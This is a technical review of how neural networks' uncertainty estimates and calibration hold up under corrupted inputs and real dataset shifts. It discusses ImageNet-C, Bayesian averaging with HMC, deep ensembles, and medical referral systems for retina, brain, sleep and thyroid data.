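Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test of this kind. They applied 15 types of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity, and called the resulting 75 damaged sets ImageNet-C. The types fall into four groups:

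- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera that moves quickly towards the object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital damage:** altered contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

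CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to train on clean images and use the corrupted ones only for testing. They also supplied one extra corruption type per group, so later studies use between 15 and 19 types.

Better accuracy on clean images only partly carries over to damaged ones. ResNet-50, a standard image network, made 55% as many errors as the much older AlexNet on clean photographs, but on average 77% as many on the damaged photographs.

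The benchmarks use software to damage the images, so a classifier's response can be measured precisely. But the results can't be used to predict the error rate in a hospital or on a camera, because that rate depends on how often each fault occurs in practice, and a benchmark average gives frosted glass and low light equal weight.

### Calibration as the damage grows

The first large comparison of uncertainty methods on these images came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They used 16 types of damage at five severities, which gives 80 damaged sets for each collection. Besides Bayesian methods and deep ensembles, they tested temperature scaling, a cheap correction for overconfidence. It divides all of a network's raw scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

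$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 2.2, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 90% at $T=1$ and 75% at $T=2$. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on clean validation images, then keep it fixed.

For each collection, the table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 damaged sets. The deep ensemble has ten members, and last-layer dropout switches off units only immediately before the output layer.

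| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

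Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly damaged images, but its ECE rose sharply as the damage grew. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images with an average confidence of 97%, and a $T$ fitted on those images lowers the confidence to 90%. Heavy blur then cuts accuracy to 60%. It also moves the raw scores closer together, which lowers confidence, but perhaps only to 80%. Because $T$ stays the same when the error rate changes, the classifier is now overconfident by 20 percentage points.

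Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements, and corrupted the inputs by replacing categories with random ones. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it.

Deep ensembles held up best on both image collections. Having more weights did not by itself explain their advantage, because doubling the filters in an ordinary network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks in the ensemble. Every method's calibration, including the ensemble's, got worse as the corruption increased.

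A weaker classifier can also have a low ECE. On ImageNet, Monte Carlo dropout had less than half the median ECE of the ordinary network, but its median Brier score was worse (0.754 against 0.733). The Brier score also reflects accuracy and ranking, so dropout must have done worse on these, by enough to outweigh its better calibration.

Wilson and Izmailov repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2020 to compare deep ensembles with MultiSWAG, which samples 20 networks around each separately trained solution. With heavy blur, MultiSWAG had a clearly better negative log-likelihood (NLL), even when both methods used many training runs. With mild blur, its advantage was largest when there were only a few training runs. MultiSWA, which keeps one averaged network per training run, also beat the deep ensemble, so some of MultiSWAG's gain came from better-placed networks and only the rest from sampling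 around them.

Later work on clean images found that MultiSWAG was underconfident and that plain ensembles of ten or more networks had better log-likelihood. The results are consistent if underconfidence hurts MultiSWAG on clean images but helps it on damaged ones, where accuracy can fall some way before an underconfident classifier becomes overconfident. Wilson and Izmailov did not test this explanation. NLL also doesn't measure whether MultiSWAG's errors were easier to flag.

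New methods are still being tested on CIFAR-10-C, and which one does best still depends on the measure. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) proposes a probabilistic version of attention, the central operation in transformer networks. Its method had the lowest ECE at every severity, averaged over 19 types of corruption, although a competitor was better calibrated on the clean images. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adds randomness to the network's activation functions instead of its weights. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, this method had the best NLL and ECE, Monte Carlo dropout had the best accuracy, and a Laplace approximation had the best Brier score.

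### Finding errors as the damage grows

Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well uncertainty scores separate errors from correct answers as images become more corrupted. On ImageNet, the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant from clean photographs to corruption severity five, while accuracy fell from 78.5% for the ordinary network to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, AUROC and accuracy fell together.

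The example of stability on ImageNet uses Monte Carlo dropout, but the curves had much the same shape for the other methods, including the ordinary network. The stability is therefore not specific to sampling weights. The one exception was the distance-based Mahalanobis score, which ranked errors poorly at every severity.

A stable AUROC also does not guarantee that accepted answers stay reliable. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones at every severity. The table shows the results for 1,000 images at two levels of accuracy.

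| | Clean images | Heavily damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 785 | 250 |
| Correct answers accepted | 628 | 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 | 188 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 8% | 48% |

The score separates right from wrong answers equally well in both columns, but the classifier now makes three and a half times as many errors, and a quarter of them still pass. The system would need a much stricter threshold to get back to an 8% error rate. Real thresholds may perform better or worse than this, because damage to the inputs also shifts the scores.

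Deferring the images the model is uncertain about still helps. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the gain as accuracy averaged over all levels of deferral minus accuracy without deferral. On ImageNet, this gain grew as the corruption became more severe, since there were more errors to remove.

They suggest that the results may differ between the two collections because ImageNet's training photographs cover so much of the variety of natural images that damaged ones are less unfamiliar to the network. Their experiments can't confirm this because the two set-ups differed in other ways. The ImageNet networks started from pre-trained weights, while the CIFAR-10 networks had another architecture and started from scratch. Error detection on clean images also differed, and the best methods' AUROC of 0.95 on clean CIFAR-10 left a lot of room for it to drop. Training the same architecture in the same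 way on small and large subsets of one collection would help to separate these explanations.

The ImageNet result also applies more narrowly to calibration than to ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues found that corruption hardly worsened ECE on ImageNet, and that two methods improved, but they compared clean images only with images at severity one. Ovadia and colleagues tested up to severity five and found that the calibration of ImageNet networks got worse.

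### Recognising that an image is damaged

A system could instead try to recognise damaged images and send them all to a person. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this with an equal mix of clean ImageNet photographs and ones damaged at severity two, which reduces accuracy by 27%. A score did well if it was higher for the damaged photographs.

At severity two, the Mahalanobis score came first, but its settings had been tuned on images with exactly this severity of damage. A related method that also measures distance from the training data, but had no such tuning, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. At severity three, deep ensembles did better than the Mahalanobis score, and so did shallow ensembles, which share one network body and have several output layers. At severities four and five, the Mahalanobis score did worse than the softmax confidence of an ordinary network.

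All the methods detected damaged images better as the damage became more severe. Mild damage already causes the classifier to make more mistakes, but its uncertainty barely distinguishes these images from clean ones.

Disagreement scores had no general advantage on corrupted inputs. The shallow ensemble performed only as well as the ordinary network when Mucsányi and colleagues replaced its best score with mutual information. For Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement scores matched the others at the lowest severity but did worse than them as severity increased.

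### Why exact averaging can do worse than one network

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate approximation of the posterior available, did worse than a single ordinary network on heavily pixelated images. On CIFAR-10 with the heaviest pixelation, the HMC average classified 44% of images correctly and the single network 69%, although HMC had been more than five percentage points better on clean images. This is surprising because, if disagreement between plausible networks warns of unfamiliar inputs, a more accurate posterior should give a better warning.

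Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data never constrain. Their simplest example is a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the edge are black, with value zero, in every training image. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

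$$u = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \text{output} = \max(0, u)$$

Let $x_k$ be a pixel that is always zero. Then $w_k x_k = 0$ for every training image, and the predictions on the training data are the same whatever the value of $w_k$. The likelihood therefore depends only on the other weights, $w_{\text{rest}}$. With a prior that treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_k, w_{\text{rest}} \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{does not involve } w_k}\; p(w_k).$$

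So training leaves the posterior for $w_k$ equal to its prior, and every sampled network draws this weight at random from that prior.

Ordinary training looks for the single most probable setting of the weights. The Gaussian prior of variance 0.01 that Izmailov and colleagues used for the digits adds $50\,w_k^2$ to the loss. The rest of the loss doesn't depend on $w_k$ for any training image, so this weight-decay term drives $w_k$ to zero.

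The difference has no effect on clean digits. Now suppose 64 pixels are always zero in training, and test images have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 on every pixel, the strength Izmailov and colleagues used. In a sampled network, the 64 weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so each product $w_k x_k$ has a variance of $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$. Together, the products add a random amount to $u$ with a variance of $64 \times 0.09 = 5.76$, or a standard deviation of 2.4.

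A unit should stay off if the rest of the image gives it $u = -1.5$. In the ordinary network it does, because the 64 weights are zero. In about 27% of the sampled networks, the random amount exceeds 1.5 and the unit switches on. Likewise, a unit with $u = 1.5$ wrongly switches off in about 27% of them. Noise on the remaining pixels disturbs both kinds of network, but only the sampled networks have this extra disturbance, which changes the input to later layers.

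Averaging over many networks does not cancel the random amounts, even though they are as often positive as negative, because the unit sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. Averaged over the sampled networks, the unit that should output zero outputs about 0.39. In a linear model the random amounts do cancel, and the average prediction is the same as the single network's.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs don't vary in some direction, and pixels that are always zero are a special case. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training, weights of 1 and 1 give the same result as weights of 3 and −1. When both pixels are 0.5, for example, each pair of weights gives 1.0. If noise changes the pixels to 0.6 and 0.4, the first pair still gives 1.0, but the second gives 1.4. Weight decay favours 1 and 1, because the squared weights add up to 2 instead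 of 10. The posterior includes many pairs with the right sum but very different individual values.

This general form matters for image networks because most have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, so no weight belongs to a single edge pixel. But the patches a filter sees also hardly vary in some directions, for instance because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Izmailov and colleagues found that the weights of sampled networks matched the prior almost exactly along such directions, while those of ordinary networks were close to zero.

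The explanation also predicts which kinds of corruption will reduce accuracy. Noise adds variation in every direction, including those that were constant in training. Shifting an image sideways barely changes its small patches, and convolutional networks sampled with HMC performed well on shifted digits. The table gives accuracy on the digits for a network without convolutions.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Changed brightness |
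|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% |

### A different prior, and why cheaper methods suffer less

If the prior causes the trouble, changing it should help. The usual prior gives every weight the same variance. Izmailov and colleagues propose one for the first layer that follows the training inputs, which they call EmpCov (for empirical covariance):

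$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the training inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ in the 64-pixel example, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the random amount added to $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 2.4, so a unit at −1.5 would almost never switch on. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

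On the digits, a convolutional network sampled with HMC correctly classified 58.3% of images with Gaussian noise under the new prior, compared with 32.7% under the usual one. On CIFAR-10, the new prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, though not for every type of corruption. A single ordinary network still did better on images with altered contrast.

EmpCov was designed for a different kind of corruption and did little for digits with changed brightness or fog, because these add roughly the same amount to every pixel. If each pixel rises by $c$, a filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights, which can switch off a unit everywhere in the image. Another prior, designed for this problem, favours filters whose weights add up to about zero. It largely fixed the problem but didn't help against Gaussian noise.

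Most approximate methods avoid the problem without a special prior because they stay close to ordinary training. Weight decay pushes the unconstrained weights towards zero in every member of a deep ensemble. SWAG estimates its spread from the weights visited late in training, when weight decay has already shrunk the unconstrained ones and they hardly move, so its Gaussian is very narrow in these directions. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units in a network that is close to the ordinary solution.

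Mean-field inference falls in between, as in the table. Its independent Gaussians can match the prior exactly for the weights on a pixel that is always zero, so it has the same weakness there. But they can't represent correlations between weights, so it doesn't fully share the more general problem.

SWAG and deep ensembles do better on damaged images because they leave out much of the posterior's spread in the directions that matter there. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they approximate the posterior well.

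Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not signal near-ignorance about an image that is slightly damaged but still easy to recognise. This answers a possible defence of exact averaging, that low accuracy on noisy images is acceptable if the uncertainty is high, since the system would defer those images. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 partly support their argument. HMC with the usual prior had better log-likelihood and ECE than a single network on average, but it was much worse than a deep ensemble under heavy damage. For impulse noise and pixelation at severity five, it was worse than the single network on both measures.

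The cause of the disagreement also matters for flagging errors. When sampled networks disagree because of random weights on pixels that carry no information about the digit, the disagreement shows that the image is unusual, but it need not be higher for images that their averaged prediction gets wrong. Izmailov and colleagues did not test this directly, as they report no AUROC for errors. Their largest networks were also small by current standards because HMC requires so much computation.

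### Degraded medical scans

Medical studies from 2026 apply similar tests to brain scans. Most are about segmentation, in which a network classifies every voxel (a small cube of the scan) as, for example, tumour or healthy tissue. The usual measure of success is the Dice score, which is 1 if the predicted region matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three copies of a strong standard network on brain tumour scans, each from a different random start. They measured disagreement as the variance of the three predicted probabilities and compared it with the softmax confidence of one network. On the original scans of 271 test patients new to all three networks, the ensemble's averaged prediction was slightly better than the single network's. Its ECE was about 0.01 lower, and its AUROC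 for wrongly classified voxels was 0.004 to 0.009 higher.

Shet and colleagues then degraded the same scans with noise, blur, altered contrast, and a bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image that MRI scanners can produce. Noise and contrast made little difference. Under the strongest bias field, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty increased by only about 5%. Disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% under that bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur.

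Disagreement did respond more strongly, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. Variance is a squared quantity, so a 23% rise means the networks' probabilities were roughly 11% further apart, and a 31% rise means about 14%. More importantly, Shet and colleagues don't compare the rise with the normal differences between patients. A hospital can use a one-quarter rise in the average to notice that its scans as a whole have changed, but to flag one patient's scan, the rise has to be large relative to those differences. Disagreement also became no better at locating mistakes as the scans got worse, with its AUROC for wrongly classified voxels falling from about 0.87 to 0.86.

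In that study, Shet and colleagues limited the damage to mild levels that looked realistic to them. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) went much further, applying eight types of damage at five severities and using Monte Carlo dropout to estimate uncertainty. Severe Gaussian noise reduced one network's Dice score for the whole tumour from 0.990 to 0.089. Uncertainty rose with the damage and detected failures with an AUROC of 0.843. However, the images were of a synthetic phantom, not patients, and the near-perfect score on clean images suggests that segmenting it was much easier than segmenting real tumours.

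Evidence from patients whose scans vary in quality is weaker. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined several programs that outline the hippocampus, a small brain structure involved in memory, and compared their uncertainty with the severity of motion artefacts. Uncertainty tended to rise with severity, but the rank correlation was only 0.30 to 0.36, so many poor scans must have had lower uncertainty than better ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2021 network designed to predict the uncertainty due to particular artefacts, whose score had a correlation with human ratings of segmentation quality of magnitude 0.745.

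The two correlations measure different things, because a scan can be poor and still give a correct outline. Testing whether uncertainty flags mistakes requires comparing it with the quality of the outline, as the 2021 work did. The hippocampus study recommends this for future work. Its ensemble consisted of different software packages, so its results are weak evidence about sampling the weights of a single architecture.

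## New sites, instruments and populations

Moving a classifier to another hospital can change the scanner, the patients, the share of them who are ill and how people label the images, all at once, whereas a corruption benchmark changes only the images. The classes stay the same, so researchers can still check whether the classifier's mistakes get high uncertainty, but they usually can't tell which change caused the mistakes.

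### A classifier that looks better abroad

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 retina photographs from the United States to detect diabetic eye damage serious enough to need a specialist, and tuned every method on American images only. They then tested the networks on 42,670 photographs from the same collection and on 2,929 noisier photographs from India, taken of different patients with different cameras. In each test set they ranked the images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, set aside the most uncertain ones as if referring them to a specialist, and scored the classifier on the rest.

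The table shows the error rate on all images and on the 30% that remain after referring the most uncertain 70%. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | US, all images | US, most certain 30% | India, all images | India, most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 11.4% | 3.5% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
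| Mean-field inference | 14.3% | 4.1% | 15.9% | 7.3% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 12.2% | 3.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% |

On the American images, referral cut the error rate by more than two thirds for every method in the table. On the Indian images, the point-estimate network had a slightly higher error rate on those it was most certain about than it did overall, and dropout had only a slightly lower one.

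A routine check would have missed this. The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, and the point-estimate network's was higher on the Indian images (0.922) than on the American ones (0.874). Nearly every method met the British National Health Service's minimum standard on the Indian images, while only dropout and its ensemble had met it on the American ones. Band and colleagues warn that a clinic looking only at the usual measure could conclude that the classifier was ready for use. On the 30% of Indian images where the point-estimate network was most certain, its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than guessing.

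The American results also did not predict which method's uncertainty would be most useful in India. Dropout had the best accuracy and AUROC on the American data at every level of referral, and mean-field inference was among the worst, yet mean-field inference did best on this measure in India. It did not have this advantage in a second experiment, in which Band and colleagues left severe cases out of training and then tested on them. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the images, while the point-estimate network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Mean-field inference did worse than the point-estimate network and gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases it missed.

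### Less confident, and sometimes better calibrated

In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues studied the level of confidence under real shifts on a wider range of tasks. They used six from WILDS, a public collection in which the test data come from different places, times or people than the training data. In three image tasks, a network identifies the animal in wildlife camera photographs from new locations (182 species), the building or land use in satellite images from different years (62 categories), or the genetic treatment of cells from new batches of experiments (1,139 treatments). In two text tasks, it predicts whether a comment is toxic or how many stars a new reviewer gave a product. In the last task, it estimates the wealth of an area from satellite images, so it predicts a number instead of a class.

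They compared ordinary training with dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace and several kinds of variational inference, and built ensembles of most of these. The table gives their results for the wildlife cameras. A negative signed calibration error means overconfidence, and the average confidence is the accuracy minus the signed error.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed calibration error |
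|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 70.8% | 84.8% | −0.140 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 76.7% | −0.015 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 85.0% | −0.117 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2% | 79.5% | −0.033 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4% | 74.6% | −0.052 |
| Ensemble of Laplace networks | 73.9% | 69.3% | +0.046 |

Ensembling raised accuracy and lowered confidence in each pair. For the point-estimate network, these changes closed nearly all of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The single Laplace network was only mildly overconfident, so the same changes made its ensemble about as underconfident as the single network had been overconfident. Seligmann and colleagues saw this pattern across the image tasks and concluded that ensembles are typically less confident than single networks, which improves calibration only if the single networks were overconfident enough.

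Under a harder shift, ensembling did not lower confidence nearly enough. Seligmann and colleagues scored each method on the satellite task by its worst of five world regions. The point-estimate network was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 84%, and the deep ensemble was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 61%. Last-layer Laplace, one of the better-calibrated single-basin methods on the wildlife photographs, was right only about 21% of the time. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 10 raised that to 24%, so too few samples was not the main cause of its low accuracy.

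Ensembles did not improve accuracy on the two text tasks, and they were almost never better calibrated than the single networks. Seligmann and colleagues had fine-tuned a pre-trained language model for these tasks, and they suspect that the members started so close together that they all ended in the same basin. That can't be the whole explanation, because their ensembles for the three image classification tasks also started from shared pre-trained weights, differing only in a freshly initialised last layer, and those ensembles did improve.

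In Sørensen and colleagues' study of mouse sleep recordings, a correction fitted at the original site did little to improve calibration on shifted data. The networks were well calibrated on familiar mice, with an ECE of 0.017 for one architecture and 0.015 for the other. Averaged over five shifted collections, the ECE rose to 0.077 and 0.071. Temperature scaling fitted on validation data from the original source gave a shifted ECE of 0.072 and 0.071. The networks were only slightly miscalibrated on the original data, so the fitted temperature had little effect. A deep ensemble of ten networks reduced the shifted ECE to 0.047 for the first architecture, but only to 0.066 for the second.

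### Ranking errors in other laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues measured how well uncertainty identifies the windows of a recording that a laboratory should check by hand. Calibration does not show this, and Seligmann and colleagues did not measure it on the real shifts. Sørensen and colleagues trained on 169 day-long recordings of healthy mice from one company's laboratory and tested on 36 more. Their shifted data were 28 recordings of mice with a form of narcolepsy, also from the company, and four small collections from outside laboratories, with 4 to 8 recordings each. Two of the outside collections came from ordinary mice, one from mutant mice and one from rats. The outside laboratories also placed their electrodes differently. One of the network's three inputs came from deep in the brain in the company's recordings and from the brain's surface in the outside ones.

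The comparison covers nine approximate Bayesian methods on two architectures. U-Sleep is a convolutional network adapted from human sleep scoring, and CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer, which carries information from one window to the next. The methods include variational gradient descent, which learns the centre of a Gaussian but keeps its width fixed. The uncertainty score is always the entropy of the (averaged) prediction.

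The table shows three uses of that score. AURC (lower is better) measures how well deferring uncertain windows reduces errors on the shifted collections. The other columns give AUROCs (0.5 is guessing) for telling shifted recordings from familiar ones and for finding windows that human scorers marked as containing artifacts.

| Method | U-Sleep: AURC | U-Sleep: shifted recordings | U-Sleep: artifacts | CNN-GRU: AURC | CNN-GRU: shifted recordings | CNN-GRU: artifacts |
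|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate network | 0.054 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.055 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.054 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.055 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| SWA | 0.049 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SWAG | 0.041 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.052 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Variational gradient descent | 0.076 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.049 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.052 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.050 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
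| SGLD | 0.041 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.042 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.027 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.036 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| MultiSWA | 0.028 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.055 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.026 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

For U-Sleep, the three methods that combine separately trained networks halved the AURC. Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy, since MultiSWAG misclassified 11.1% of the shifted windows and the single network 15.4%. But the error rate fell by only 28% while the AURC fell by 52%, so the ranking must have improved too. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking for the given error rate and 1 is chance, the score fell from roughly 0.29 to 0.19. These figures are approximate because the accuracies and AURCs are averages over collections with different error rates.

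The gain for CNN-GRU was smaller. The plain deep ensemble had the best AURC, 0.036, which is just below the single network's range across training runs (0.038 to 0.072). The ranges for the ensembles are also too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues drew all the ensembles from one pool of 20 trained networks.

With CNN-GRU, SWA, like MultiSWA, was better at recognising shifted recordings but no better at catching errors. It raised average entropy from 0.23 to 0.32 nats on shifted recordings and only from 0.12 to 0.15 on familiar ones, but accuracy on the shifted recordings did not improve. Higher entropy on a recording helps to catch errors only if the increase is larger for misclassified windows than for correctly classified ones.

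Averaging over many windows also makes a shifted recording easier to recognise. Sørensen and colleagues scored each recording by its average entropy over a day's 21,600 four-second windows. Even so, their best Bayesian method reached an AUROC of 0.85. Two established sleep-scoring programs did slightly better, at 0.86 and 0.88, although their probabilities were much less accurate.

The single U-Sleep network's uncertainty detected artifacts worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. The network tended to be more confident on windows with artifacts than on clean ones, with average entropies of 0.20 and 0.24 nats. SGLD raised the AUROC to 0.66 for U-Sleep, and MultiSWA reached 0.71 for CNN-GRU, but no method was strong on both architectures. An artifact doesn't always hide the sleep stage, so some of the confident predictions on these windows may have been right.

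### Whether disagreement is the better score after a shift

Sørensen and colleagues found little sign that mutual information, which isolates disagreement among the sampled networks, catches errors better than entropy on data from a new source. For the three U-Sleep ensembles, AURC on shifted data was lower, and so better, with entropy (0.026 to 0.028) than with mutual information (0.031 to 0.034). Mutual information was ahead for a few of the single-basin methods on CNN-GRU, but only by 0.002 or 0.003, far less than the variation between training runs. It helped somewhat with artifacts, where SWAG on CNN-GRU reached 0.74 with mutual information and 0.69 with entropy.

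Two people had scored each of the outside recordings, so Sørensen and colleagues could also test whether uncertainty was higher where the scorers disagreed. Entropy had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77 for this across methods, and Bayesian averaging brought no consistent gain. Mutual information was generally less informative, at 0.59 to 0.74. For the U-Sleep deep ensemble, the average entropy of the individual members did best, at 0.80, against 0.77 for total entropy and 0.69 for mutual information. The theory predicts this, because a window that two experts score differently is ambiguous for every network. But this advantage didn't hold consistently across the other methods.

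A thyroid study compares the scores more cleanly, although on familiar images. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to tell malignant from benign thyroid nodules (lumps in the gland), using 5,000 ultrasound images from a public collection. Each image was tested once, by an ensemble that had not trained on it. All the scores came from the same ensemble predictions, so differences in AURC reflect ranking alone. AURC was 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for variance and 0.031 for softmax confidence, and the order was the same in all five test splits.

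The softmax confidence of a single network had an AURC of 0.032, almost as good as the confidence of the five-member average and clearly better than the mutual information of all five. Sadib and colleagues had chosen mutual information as their main score before the comparison because they wanted to test disagreement between the networks, and they kept it for the rest of the study.

### A threshold carried to a second site

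Sadib and colleagues turned the scores into a complete referral system, then applied it unchanged to a second collection. The system sends an image to a radiologist if mutual information is above a threshold, which they call the gate. For the remaining images, it uses the averaged probability of malignancy: it suggests no biopsy below a lower limit, recommends one above an upper limit, and defers to the radiologist in between.

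They set all three thresholds on 400 labelled images held out of training. At the 80% setting, the gate passes the 80% of these images with the least disagreement. They then chose the probability limits to target at least 98% benign nodules among the "no biopsy" suggestions and at least 95% malignant ones among the biopsy recommendations.

The second collection had 614 images, 38% of them malignant, compared with 71% in the first. Each nodule was marked with a box in the first collection and a traced outline in the second, so the network's input images were cropped differently. On the new images, the AUROC for malignancy fell from 0.938 to 0.787 and the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

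In their main results, Sadib and colleagues report that 31% of familiar images and 84% of outside images go to a radiologist. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first uses the 80% gate and the second a 50% gate, which defers more images in both groups. The table also reports the 80% gate on outside images, and that result can be compared directly with the 31%.

| Outcome | Familiar images, 80% gate | Outside images, 80% gate | Outside images, 50% gate |
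|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist review | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Malignant share of biopsy recommendations | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

At the same setting, the share of images for review roughly doubled, from 31% to 63%. The 50% gate tells a similar story. It should pass about half of the familiar images, so at least about half would go to review at home. Only 20.5% of the outside images passed. (The outside test used a separate ensemble that Sadib and colleagues trained for the purpose in the same way, so the comparison is close but not exact.)

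The extra review did not make the remaining answers safe. At the 80% gate, 83 of the 221 nodules that the system recommended for biopsy (38%) were benign, although the limits had been chosen to keep this share to 5%. The disagreement score rose on the new images and the system became more cautious, but many errors still had low disagreement and a high predicted probability of malignancy.

All the "no biopsy" suggestions were correct, but there were only six. Even if the true error rate for such suggestions were 39%, six in a row would be correct about one time in twenty.

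### Why the threshold stopped working

A change in how common the disease is can break a probability threshold even if the images themselves look the same. Suppose that malignant nodules at the new site look exactly like malignant nodules at the old one, and likewise for benign nodules. Let $\pi$ be the share of malignant nodules at the old site and $\pi'$ the share at the new one. A calibrated probability $p$ at the old site then corresponds to a probability $p'$ at the new one, where

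$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Malignant nodules make up 71.5% of the first collection and 38.4% of the second, so the last factor is about 0.25. A nodule with a probability of 0.92 at the old site has odds of 11.5 to 1. Multiplying by 0.25 gives odds of 2.9 to 1, a probability of 0.74. An upper limit of 0.92 that was strict enough at the old site would therefore let through many more benign nodules at the new one.

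This effect explains only part of the thyroid result. On familiar images, the system recommended a biopsy for 79.8% of malignant nodules and 10.4% of benign ones. If those rates had held in the second collection, about 83% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy would have been malignant. Only 62% were, because the system recommended a biopsy for just 58% of the malignant nodules and for 22% of the benign ones. The network was worse at telling the two apart in the second collection, and correcting for prevalence can't fix that.

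The uncertainty gate also fails because its threshold is a fixed amount of disagreement, and a new scanner or a different cropping method can raise disagreement on right and wrong answers alike. The system then defers many images it would have classified correctly. On the Indian retina photographs, the point-estimate network failed in the opposite direction, because a referral rule based on its entropy kept images that were as likely to be misclassified as any others.

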